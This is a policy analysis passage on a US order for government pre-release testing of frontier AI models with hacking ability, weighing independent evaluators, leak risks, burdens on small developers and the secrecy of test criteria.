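In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu criticises the order because the NSA's director both sets the threshold for covered models and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards independently, while federal agencies keep the final decision. These centres don't take money from the developers whose models they would assess, but adding more evaluators could lengthen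 the delay.

Liu accepts that an extra assessor would take time and resources, but thinks this is manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure facilities and trained staff. These would save set-up time, but they wouldn't help much if a centre had to wait for the NSA to finish before starting, as the UK AISI example shows.

A second worry is that more early access could lead to leaks, because more people would know about an unreleased model. Government systems that hold details of several companies' models would also be an attractive target for hackers. The Congressional Research Service raises this risk and adds that companies could face more probing questions about their training data and model designs. The order tries to limit the danger by subjecting access to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats and intellectual property.

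The risk depends on what leaves the company. An evaluator who connects to a model on the developer's computers can reveal the launch date or a test result, but can't easily steal the model. Testing in a classified facility may involve moving a copy of the model there, which requires much stronger security. For launch dates alone, a confidentiality agreement may be enough, as Regulation FD lets companies share nonpublic information with people who agree to keep it secret.

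Smaller developers have a different complaint. Stan argues that a secret framework favours the large companies that have read it, since the others have to prepare without knowing the rules. Even published rules can burden small firms more. If a review took ten people a month, it would occupy 10% of the staff at a company of 100 but only 0.2% at one of 5,000.

The order covers only models with advanced hacking ability, which few small companies build, and participation is voluntary. But a small developer can't tell whether its model is close to a threshold it isn't allowed to see, and customers may come to expect government testing from every company. Large firms seem divided on whether the scheme helps them, since OpenAI reportedly supported the May draft while Musk and Zuckerberg opposed it.

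The government has a reasonable case for keeping the test questions secret, because a developer could train a model on published questions. OpenAI suspected this had happened by accident when Astra scored 100% on a public hacking benchmark. This risk doesn't justify hiding the timetable. The White House could keep the benchmark classified and still publish how to apply, how long a review takes, who counts as a trusted partner and whether other evaluators may test at the same time. Liu similarly asks NIST to publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners.
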